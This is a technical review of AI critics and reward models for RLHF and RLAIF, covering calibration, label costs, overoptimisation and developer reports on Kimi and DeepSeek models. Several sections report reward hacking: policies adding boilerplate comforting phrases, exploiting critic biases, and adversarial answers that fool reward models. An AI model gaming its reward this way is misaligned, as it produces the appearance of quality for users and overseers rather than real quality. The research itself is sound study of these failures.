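A high agreement rate does not guarantee any saving. If 90% of answers are good and a critic approves 90% of them at random, it agrees with people 82% of the time and its average score is exactly right. But its verdicts are unrelated to the quality of individual answers, so the multiplier is 1. High agreement also does little to rule out bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a critic with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 points. The critic's ranking of two models is certain to be right only if their scores differ by more than 20 points.

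In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when the strongest critics judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a critic's probabilities instead of its plain verdicts raised the multiplier. With probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B's multiplier was slightly above 2 when it judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B, but below 2 when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The models date from 2024, but the limit depends on how the critic compares with the model it judges, so it still applies when both improve together.

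The limit of 2 is less restrictive when one policy is compared with another. If the win rate is 50%, any useful critic agrees with people more often than that, and the condition for the proof fails. The correlation still limits the saving. If the critic's errors are equally common in both directions and it agrees with people a share a of the time, then ρ = 2a − 1, and the largest possible share of human labels saved is (2a − 1)²:

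| Critic's agreement with people | Human labels saved at most |
|---|---|
| 73% | 21% |
| 78% | 31% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 64% |

The 85% row fits Dorner and colleagues' second test, which used MT-Bench, where people compare chatbots' replies. GPT-4 agreed with experts on about 85% of comparisons, and the multiplier approached 2 for some models but never reached it.

A critic that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could get past the limit, raising the multiplier to as much as 4. Such a critic can exist when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised critic. Sampling some kinds of question more heavily might also help, although it rarely gained more than a factor of 2 in the researchers' tests. Their argument applies equally to cheap crowdworkers whose labels stand in for those of experts.

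Dorner and colleagues' theorem is about measuring an average, not about training. A developer who trains a policy on AI labels accepts some bias to get more labels, and the policy may still turn out well, as Google's did. The theorem matters when the developer wants to measure how good the policy is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that suits one model's answers may not suit the other's.

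### Pooling human and AI labels

The simplest way to mix human and AI labels in training is to put them in one data set, as Lee and colleagues did for summarization. They sampled summaries from the supervised baseline and the policy they had trained with human labels, used the largest PaLM 2 model to label preferences between them, and trained a new reward model on both the AI and human labels.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Corrected for length |
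|---|---|---|
| Mixed-label policy beats supervised baseline | 71% | 61% |
| Human-label policy beats supervised baseline | 74% | 67% |
| Mixed-label policy beats human-label policy | 48% | 46% |

The raw differences between the two trained policies were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that AI labels did harm. Adding them to a large set of human labels also brought no obvious benefit. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two other approaches, which are to train on AI labels first and then collect human labels on the resulting policy's answers, or to use far more AI labels than human ones.

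Developers who use far more AI labels than human ones would need to weight them carefully. Suppose 73% of people prefer summary A, and the critic gives A a probability of 0.83. If the pool holds ten AI labels for every human one on such pairs, a reward model that fits the pool will predict 0.82. The human labels have almost no influence on that prediction, although they are the only evidence of what people want. Developers can give the human labels more weight, or keep them out of the pool and use them for something else.

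### Spending human effort where it changes the result

Routing sends some comparisons to people and the rest to a model. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 comparisons. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on a given mixture of these labels, then chose the mixture with the highest predicted performance. The resulting reward models did better than those trained only on human labels or only on AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. But building the router required the first 10,000 human labels, which would cost $6,700 at the 2023 price, so routing saves money only if the router also works on later data.

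*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how human judgement can guide AI labelling. People verify a small "gold" set of comparisons, and language models label a larger "silver" set. The developers train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones. They then find unlabelled comparisons similar to those the model got wrong, and language models label these with similar gold examples in the prompt. After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, the system filters tens of millions more without further human work.

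The number of new comparisons depends on the reward model's confidence. For each gold comparison the model gets wrong, the system retrieves eight similar ones. If the model gets the comparison right with confidence p, the system retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is three at p = 0.7 and one at p = 0.95. Calibration therefore affects where the labelling effort goes, because if the model is overconfident, the system retrieves too few comparisons similar to those the model only just gets right.

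The developers tested the parts of this system separately in the first round. Filtering new comparisons with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score 0.9 points above the result from their unaided labels. In a larger test, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on the starting reward model, as one would expect if errors rather than a shortage of labels were limiting the model.

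How people did the checking mattered as much as whether they did it:

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new comparisons (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also a strict protocol, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The annotators labelled a different subset of comparisons in each condition, and the choice of subset alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling is therefore too small to be convincing. The most useful labels combined human and AI judgement, since annotators could consult a language model but had to make the final decision. Several of the benchmarks test factual or logical correctness, which search engines and code execution help to establish, so the gain from aided labelling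 might be smaller for matters of taste. The scores also measure only the reward models, not the policies trained on them.

Du and colleagues instead choose which comparisons to label, allowing for the critic's bias. Their method models the critic's log-odds as the human margin plus a deviation specific to that critic, and favours comparisons that can separate the two. Suppose people value detail, while the critic values both detail and length. If the more detailed answer is always longer in a set of comparisons, we can't tell from the AI labels how much of the critic's preference comes from each. We can separate the two effects with a set in which the more detailed answer is sometimes shorter. A standard design that ignores the critic's bias would treat both sets as equally informative.

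The test used 49,635 archived comparisons from Arena, with labels from 17 critics. Budgets ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 AI labels. The main measure was regret, the estimated loss from using the policy implied by the learned reward instead of one based on a large set of human preferences. All of the rows below start from the same initial fit:

| Labels added | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human choices |
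|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Human only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human and AI, random comparisons | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Human and AI, most uncertain comparisons | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Human and AI, matched design that ignores critic bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Human and AI, Du and colleagues' design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Their design lowered regret by 29.1% compared with the matched design and did better in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. It improved predictions of individual choices by only 0.06 percentage points, and no one trained a language model on the resulting rewards. More strikingly, human labels alone did worse than no new labels, presumably because there were at most a few hundred noisy votes, too few to fit a reward. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons, a common rule in active learning, also did much worse than choosing at random.

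The budgets leave out the cost of the 8,575 earlier comparisons, labelled by both humans and AI, that the researchers used to learn how each critic deviates from people. At $0.67 each, the human labels would cost about $5,700, compared with $343 for the largest human budget in the test. In a simulation, how well Du and colleagues' design performed against the matched design depended on the amount of earlier data. Their design had higher risk when there was little earlier data, about the same risk when the earlier data matched the new sample in size, and lower risk when there was twice as much.

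### Choices at low, middle and high budgets

When a developer has no more than about a thousand human labels, the results favour training on AI labels and keeping the human ones for checks. Du and colleagues' experiment suggests that so few labels make a poor training set by themselves. A test set of 625 labels gives a standard error of 2 percentage points for a win rate near 50%, and a smaller sample can show whether the critic needs recalibration on the task. Random selection is the better starting point for choosing which comparisons to label, because the more elaborate design depends on thousands of earlier human labels.

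With several thousand to a few tens of thousands of human labels, a developer can correct the critic as well as test it. The Skywork results support paying for fewer, more careful labels, concentrating on comparisons that the reward model gets wrong, and showing the critic similar human-checked examples. Collecting both human and AI labels on an initial random sample also lets the developer work out which comparisons to send to humans and which to the AI. The developer should keep about 2,500 human labels out of training to measure the final win rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point.

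With a budget of a hundred thousand or more, human labels can train the reward model directly, and Lee and colleagues' null result gives little reason to add AI labels to the training data. Lambert's account suggests spending the money on successive batches that cover the current policy's answers, with time between batches to revise the instructions. A critic can still filter out bad comparisons or provide quick feedback between deliveries. For the final evaluation, a critic that agrees with people 78% of the time can replace at most about a third of the human labels, no matter how little its own labels cost.

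## Training runs: whether the critic stays calibrated while a policy optimises against it

Even a critic that never changes can become miscalibrated during training, because the policy learns to write more of the answers the critic overrates.

Suppose that among a million of the starting policy's answers to a prompt, a critic gives 10,000 a 0.95 probability of being good, and 95% of them are. Another ten are all bad, but the critic gives them 0.99 because they contain a stock phrase. The rest score far lower. A calibration test on a thousand answers would almost certainly miss the ten. If the reward is the critic's probability, the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the odds of a stock-phrase answer relative to one of the 10,000 by exp(0.04/β). With β = 0.01, that factor is 55 and the stock phrase appears in about 5% of answers, rising to nearly all of them with β = 0.001.

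### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

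If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward in reinforcement learning followed

gold reward = d · (k − c · log d)

where k and c are fitted constants. The peak comes at log d = k/c − 1, and by about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies had a smaller c, so their policies peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes up the practical question that this leaves open, which is how far a developer can safely move a policy for a given number of comparisons.

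Gao and colleagues recalibrated the proxies in their plots by rescaling the margins to fit the gold model's probabilities on held-out comparisons. The proxy and gold scores still diverged, because rescaling doesn't change which answers a proxy ranks highest.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.8 points of quality on average, so quality would still rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

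The gold model in their experiment both supplied the labels and defined the truth, so the labels had no bias. The experiment therefore leaves out a problem that matters for RLAIF, where the AI critic can be wrong about what people want while the reward model also drifts away from the critic.

### Stock phrases and noisy labels

Bai and colleagues saw overoptimisation in the assistants they trained for Constitutional AI. After too much training, the assistants responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. One assistant, asked whether white people are superior to other races, rejected the idea and then called the user "valued and worthy exactly as you are". If the critic scores almost any reply as slightly more harmless when it includes a comforting phrase, a policy can increase its reward by adding one,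 whatever the question.

The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated replies, which seemed to help, although they gave no measurements.

Human labels lead to overoptimisation too. In *AlpacaFarm*, crowdworkers' preference for policies trained on their labels rose with the reward at first, then fell. When GPT-4 with a single prompt replaced the crowdworkers, the win rate kept rising. To reproduce the human pattern, the researchers had to combine 13 simulated annotators and reverse 25% of the labels at random. Reversing labels seemed to cause some overoptimisation even with one annotator. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which a policy can exploit.

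GPT-4 supplied the labels and also judged the results in that test, so the rising curve shows that the reward model continued to match GPT-4's preferences during optimisation. It doesn't establish that those preferences continued to match people's, or that AI labels protect against overoptimisation. Crowdworkers judged only one version of the PPO policy trained on GPT-4's labels, so their ratings can't show whether human preference for the policy rose and then fell as training continued.

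### A critic's calibration during training

Measuring calibration during training requires ground truth for answers the policy has just written. For human preferences, that means collecting new labels throughout the run. Agnihotri and Kapoor chose mathematics instead, where a program can check every final answer against a key.

The critic was a Qwen model with about 27 billion parameters and an added output layer trained for general decision-making. It was recalibrated on 1,024 labelled solutions from four older models, then frozen and used to reward a much smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B. The critic had no access to the answer key, but the training program recorded whether each of the 25,600 solutions the policy wrote over 100 training steps was correct according to the key.

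For comparison, a second critic used the same underlying model, prompt and recalibration procedure, but took its probabilities from the ordinary next-token predictions. Other runs used the answer key itself or random rewards. The last column gives accuracy on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems:

| Reward | ECE during training | Brier score during training | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
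| None (starting policy) | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Critic, token probabilities | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| Critic, decision layer | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The decision-layer critic therefore trained the policy about as well as the answer key did. Random rewards brought a gain of only 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

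The critic also showed no sign of becoming overconfident in this run. Its average probability stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, compared with 9 to 13 points for the other critic. The policy's solutions to the test problems grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average, but training on the answer key lengthened them just as much, so the growth doesn't by itself suggest that the policy was exploiting the critic.

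Halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy trained with the decision-layer critic scored 1.3 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. One reason is that the policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and in 57% of these groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so it could learn little from either critic's rewards. Another is that the training algorithm only compares rewards within a group, so underrating every solution by the same amount does not affect training.

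Calibration was worse on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The reward combined the critic's probability with partial credit for the steps before the first error. The critic's average probability of a correct answer was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the same problems with the answer key. The difference could be due to chance.

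The share of wrong answers that the critic accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout this run, so the policy does not seem to have learned to exploit it. The overconfidence more likely comes from the recalibration data, in which about 36% of the solutions were correct. If that share falls to 17%, a solution that looks just as convincing as before should have its probability lowered from 0.5 to 0.27, but a frozen correction still gives 0.5. The same mechanism would explain the underconfidence in the main run, where much more than 36% of the policy's solutions were correct. Successful training changes the share of correct solutions, so it can miscalibrate a frozen critic even if the policy doesn't exploit the critic's errors.

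The study's target was correct answers, not human preference, which also depends on style. On two benchmarks of preference pairs, a smaller reward model trained on such pairs gave better probabilities than the decision-layer critic, even after both were recalibrated in the same way. Its Brier score was 0.079 on RM-Bench and 0.153 on RewardBench 2, compared with the critic's 0.160 and 0.214. The training result comes from one short run per reward, with a critic about 16 times the size of the policy.

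### When a more accurate critic trains a worse policy

Raychev and colleagues studied creative writing, which has no answer key. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it matched 79% of held-out votes. It labelled pairs of stories to train smaller critics, which then compared new stories from each policy as the policy trained.

Critics that reasoned in writing were more accurate on fixed pairs than critics that answered directly, at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct-answer critic reached a higher peak rating, and in five of those seven the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. This study found the reversal repeatedly, whereas Google's earlier summarisation experiments had produced it once.

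Some policies also peaked and then declined. One policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning critic reached an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version's story to the final version's about 85% of the time. When the same model was used as a critic without being trained for the job, its policy was rated 542 at the same point. In a separate test, a partly trained critic with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the fully trained version, which had 82.3% accuracy.

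The two kinds of critic also learned by different methods, so the comparison does not show that reasoning is harmful. Raychev and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the final verdict may teach reasoning that works on familiar stories and fails on new ones, but they did not test this.

The gold judge's ratings are also open to doubt. It answered directly and came from the same model family as the critics, so it may have favoured the same stories as the critics that also answered directly. A different judge preferred stories from policies trained against those critics in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to even. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy at its peak opened with the same line, and a judge that rates them highly may be overrating that line.

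### Errors that help and errors that stall

Not all of a critic's errors harm training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest case, the pressure to make an answer y more likely is

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is how often the policy already writes it. A common, fairly good answer can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one.

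Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy writes the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best answer 0.1% of the time, so the average reward is −0.82. The pressure to write an answer more often is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average, which is 0.16 for the mediocre answer and 0.002 for the best one. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward approaches 0.8, and progress nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay before the policy learns the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start.

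If a critic wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the error helps, because the policy no longer gets stuck on that answer and moves straight to the best one. The opposite error, a middling reward for a bad answer that the policy writes often, can stall training even if the best answer still scores highest. If a bad answer scores higher than the best answer, the policy may learn to produce the bad one.

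Other errors make almost no difference. An answer that scores below the policy's average usually becomes rarer even if its exact score is wrong. Errors on very rare answers also have little effect, but the longer training lasts, the rarer those answers must be for the guarantee to hold. The ten overrated answers in a million might therefore ruin a long run even if they do no damage in a short one.

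Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy test for reward models by not counting a wrong ranking as an error when the rejected answer scored below the policy's average reward. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. Adjusted accuracy usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

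Choosing a critic by its calibration has the same weakness, because ECE doesn't distinguish a helpful error from a harmful one of the same size. A perfectly calibrated critic would score mediocre answers accurately, and could train the policy more slowly than a miscalibrated one. Developers can't exploit this unless they already know which answers are mediocre, but they can test critics on answers from the policy they intend to train, and check most carefully the bad answers that score above the policy's average.

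### Stronger penalties and fresh labels

The standard protection against overoptimisation is to penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the starting model but did not raise the gold reward at a given distance from that model. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In Raychev and colleagues' tests, the weakest of five penalties produced the highest-rated policy, so a strong penalty can also prevent useful learning.

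Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes addresses the cause more directly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling the latest policy's answers, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. The labels came from a gold reward model, and the policy had only 410 million parameters. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances.

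Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Using only the newest labels also helped, so the benefit did not come entirely from having more data. Gains levelled off after three rounds, roughly as Gao and colleagues had predicted. Their formula implies that the total gain from n rounds is proportional to log n, so the fourth round adds less than half as much as the second. Restarting the policy from the supervised baseline each time was safest, because badly overoptimised policies often failed to recover.

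In RLAIF, fresh labels from the same critic would keep the reward model up to date, as scoring answers directly with the critic does. But they would not correct the critic's errors, and finding those requires human labels on the policy's current answers. A sample of 100 labels can reveal a large problem, since a gap like the one between 0.28 and 0.17 would be nearly three standard errors.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

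Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported good results with simulated labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels and found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but that policies still exploited them in several cases.

The likely reason is that averaging removes only errors the models don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the best one if the errors average to zero. If they don't, it approaches the policy that is best for the biased average.

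Language models used as critics can share errors too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of AI evaluators gave a smoother reward than one evaluator, but training collapsed in the same way. The reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell.

Developers can also lower the reward when the models in an ensemble disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes two common rules: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. If three reward models all score one answer 2 but score another 5, 3 and −2, both answers have a mean of 2, but both rules favour the first.

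Disagreement is a useful warning only when it is high. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured how disagreement between two reward models correlated with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise, but it was −0.70 on answers designed to fool one of the models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to give a calibrated range for each score. It uses conformal prediction, whose standard statistical guarantees assume that new answers resemble the calibration data, an assumption that training the policy can break.

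### Adversarial retraining

Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for answers that a reward model overrated, before the main training began. They rewarded an attacking policy for writing answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. The policy exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack worked in 79% to 100% of the cases they checked.

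The researchers then retrained a reward model with about 1,000 of these answers marked as the worse of a pair, which took no extra human labelling. After two rounds, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. The best policy was only slightly better, though, and the process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. The search also can't find a bad answer that both reward models overrate.

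*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) suggests that this kind of robustness can matter more than a good fit to fixed data. A reward model given heavy adversarial training had a worse loss on held-out data than the ordinary version, but the policies trained with it were better.

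## What developers report about the critics in their own models

Most of the training runs described so far used small policies, and many used simulated labels. Developers of much larger models have also adopted AI critics, and some describe them in the technical reports they publish with a release. These reports are good evidence of what developers use and at what scale, but not of whether human labels would have produced a better model, because each release changes the architecture, the data and the training method at once.

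### Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2 with two kinds of reward. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, the reward depends on that check. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compares its own answers in pairs. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls this a self-critique rubric reward, meant to cover helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety.

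The critic compares the answers against several sets of written criteria. The core rubrics favour clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Two further rules forbid a reply from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why it is a good reply. Moonshot included these to stop the policy from getting higher scores from the critic without improving its answers. Bai and colleagues similarly rewrote their principles when their assistants became too harsh. Staff also write rubrics for particular kinds of request. Developers can make some criteria mandatory, but the critic still has some freedom to weigh the rubrics against what it has already learned.

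People therefore influence this reward mainly through the rubrics and the data first used to train the model to judge. Moonshot used a mixture of public and in-house preference data for that initial training but did not state how much of it people had labelled. A badly worded rubric affects every answer the critic judges with it, rather than the single comparison affected by a wrong label.

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on the policy's latest answers to problems that a program can check. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes this as recalibrating the critic's standards as the policy changes. This isn't recalibration in the statistical sense, because nobody compares the critic's probabilities with how often people agree with its judgments. The updates should help the critic notice factual and logical errors, but it is less clear why they would teach it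 which of two stories people prefer.

Evidence is mixed on whether calibration carries over from checkable problems to other tasks. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a correction on mathematics and applied it to general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and code. On all four, the correction lowered the calibration error of their decision-layer critic but raised that of the critic using ordinary token probabilities. All these tasks have checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't test calibration on matters of taste.

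The size of K2's rewards matters as well as their order. For each prompt, the training algorithm samples several answers and minimises the average of

[r − r̄ − τ · log(π / π_old)]²

where r is an answer's reward, r̄ is the mean reward for that prompt, π and π_old are the answer's probabilities under the new and previous policies, and τ sets how strongly training resists change. The loss for two answers would be zero if a reward difference of 1 between them multiplied their relative odds by exp(1/τ). With τ = 0.5, that is the same factor of 7.4 as in the first section. Moonshot explains how the critic ranks answers but not how a rank becomes a number, so a reader can't tell whether a narrow preference moves the policy less than an overwhelming one.

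Moonshot acknowledges one likely bias. The rubrics penalise disclaimers such as "this may not be accurate" and reward a single decisive recommendation, so the critic may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous. This may sometimes lead the model to overstate its certainty. Moonshot does not report how often its critic makes this error. Anthropic's human-labelled reward model also once scored a fluent wrong answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

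On 17 July 2025, the final K2 model ranked fifth on Arena's public leaderboard, and first among open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), based on more than 3,000 blind votes from people. It did even better on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, with the highest win rate (85.0%) of the seven models Moonshot compared. These two results can't show whether training against an AI critic makes a model especially appealing to AI judges, because the leaderboard covers other kinds of request and a different set of rivals. The human votes also can't show how much the self-critique reward contributed, since K2 was trained on example answers and checkable problems as well.

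AI judgement also shaped K2 outside this reward, in ways that a count of human and AI preference labels would miss. Models or people scored and filtered the example answers for the imitation stage. An AI judge selected which demonstrations of tool use to keep. Another model, trained to detect factual claims that the context didn't support, supplied a reward for faithfulness.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

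According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, kept neural reward models out of the reasoning training for its R1 model in 2025 because policies exploited such rewards and they were expensive. Its newer models still rely on fixed rules and test cases where these work. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the conventional reward model with a critic that judges answers using rubrics.

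The critic and the policy are the same network, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring "highly robust" and gives better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek gives no figures for either claim in its description of the critic, and doesn't say there how many annotations it used or whether people chose between answers, scored them or wrote rubrics.

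DeepSeek also doesn't say how the critic itself is rewarded. Its description fits a reward only for correct verdicts, as Raychev and colleagues used, which would push the critic towards overconfidence. It also fits a reward based on the Brier score, which would encourage calibrated probabilities.

Training the critic along with the policy also makes calibration harder to measure. Agnihotri and Kapoor froze the decision-layer critic in their training runs, so they could attribute changes in its calibration to the policy's new answers. In DeepSeek-V4, both the answers and the critic change. A calibration test at the start of training wouldn't measure the final critic, so developers would have to repeat the test during the run.

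The critic affects the released model indirectly. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains one model to match the next-token probabilities of more than ten of these specialists. The critic doesn't score answers in this last stage, but if it shifted a specialist toward a certain style, the final model can pick up that style by imitating the specialist.

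*Kimi K3* (2026) gives the size of Moonshot's next major model as 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about 1 trillion for K2 and 1.6 trillion for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe K3's critic as an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Counting only wins in such a tournament would discard the strength of each preference.

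| Model | What the critic does | Human data behind it | Published check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Compares the model's own answers, using rubrics | Preference data of unstated origin, rubrics written by staff | No agreement rate or calibration |
| Kimi K3 | Writes a rubric, then runs a tournament | Not described by Agnihotri and Kapoor | No calibration, according to Agnihotri and Kapoor |
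| DeepSeek-V4 | Judges answers with rubrics, using the policy's own network | A "minimal set" of annotations | No figures in the description of the critic |

Agnihotri and Kapoor state that none of these developers reports whether its critic's scores are calibrated. Their company publishes a competing critic, so they have an interest in saying this, but the K2 report and DeepSeek's account of its critic support their claim. They also note that Moonshot names better handling of "calibrated uncertainty" as future work. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, that phrase refers to the confidence K2 expresses in its answers to users, not to the probabilities behind its rewards.

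A critic may be well calibrated, and its developer may have tested it, even if no figure has been published. Developers may also see little need for probabilities if they use only the critic's ranking. But the same reports give dozens of benchmark scores for the finished models, so outsiders can compare those models in detail while knowing almost nothing about the judgements used to train them.

### The human labels developers still buy

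Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, and the other main job for paid people is now writing training prompts and difficult tasks. For K2, for example, people wrote the initial prompts for safety training, and experts supplied complex instructions with matching rubrics.

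Developers can also collect preferences from their users, by showing two answers side by side or by offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some train on these preferences, and others use them only to evaluate models. Lambert gives an example from ChatGPT of two answers with nearly the same content. A user forced to choose between such answers gives a nearly random label.

Very little human preference data is public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human preference sets released for models are HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, which covers a range of tasks and languages, both from NVIDIA's Nemotron team. Data is scarce partly because vendors' default terms often prohibit buyers from releasing what they make with it. New teams therefore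 often skip human labels and use AI feedback or an existing reward model.

This scarcity also limits the research. Google's training experiment, Tao and Li's study of a weak critic and Wu's work on choice blindness all used the helpful and harmless comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. Very old models wrote the replies in those comparisons, so a critic that is well calibrated on them could be poorly calibrated on what current models write. The HelpSteer sets would be a better starting point for the missing experiment, which would compare the calibration of reward models trained on human and AI labels for the same pairs.

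Even a buyer can't always be sure of the data. Lambert writes that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Preference labels are especially hard to inspect because a careless choice between two answers looks the same as a careful one.

### When paid raters use AI

Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI in their work. The article draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor, a company that hires people for AI training projects. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that people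 used AI "all the time" and that many had been caught.

According to one of the documents, a project can include more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Cox does not estimate what share of the work was affected. It is also unclear from the account whether the dismissed contractors had been choosing between answers, since OpenAI's contractors also write critiques.

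Under these rules, copied choices would probably be hard to catch. Contractors who review other people's work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which is unreliable according to the instructions. They look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and work finished very quickly. A written critique can show all these signs, but a choice of answer A has no wording to examine, so reviewers can check little except speed.

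Copied labels also do a different kind of damage from careless ones. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Choosing at random has the same effect as reversing half of one's honest labels, and choosing the worse answer reverses all of them. Both shrink the margins without systematically favouring one kind of answer. Raters who copy an AI model add that model's biases, which can push a margin either way. The table shows the effect on a pair where 73% of people prefer answer A and a fifth of the raters don't judge honestly:

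| What a fifth of the raters do | Recorded share for A | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly like the rest | 73% | 1.0 |
| Choose at random | 68% | 0.77 |
| Pick the answer they think is worse | 64% | 0.57 |
| Copy an AI model that picks A | 78% | 1.29 |
| Copy an AI model that picks B | 58% | 0.34 |

The developer pays the price of human labels for labels that a rater copied from a model, and has less control than it would with its own critic. The developer doesn't know which model the rater used, what the prompt was, or whether the model was given the answers in only one order.

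Copied labels would also make AI critics look better than they are. Suppose a critic matches an honest person's choice 75% of the time, and two honest people agree 73% of the time. Then a fifth of the raters start copying a similar model, which agrees with honest people 75% of the time and with the critic 95% of the time. If two copied labels also agree 95% of the time, the critic's measured agreement with raters rises to 79%, while agreement between two raters rises only to about 74.5%. The critic's apparent lead over a human rater grows from 2 points to about 4.5 without any improvement in the critic.

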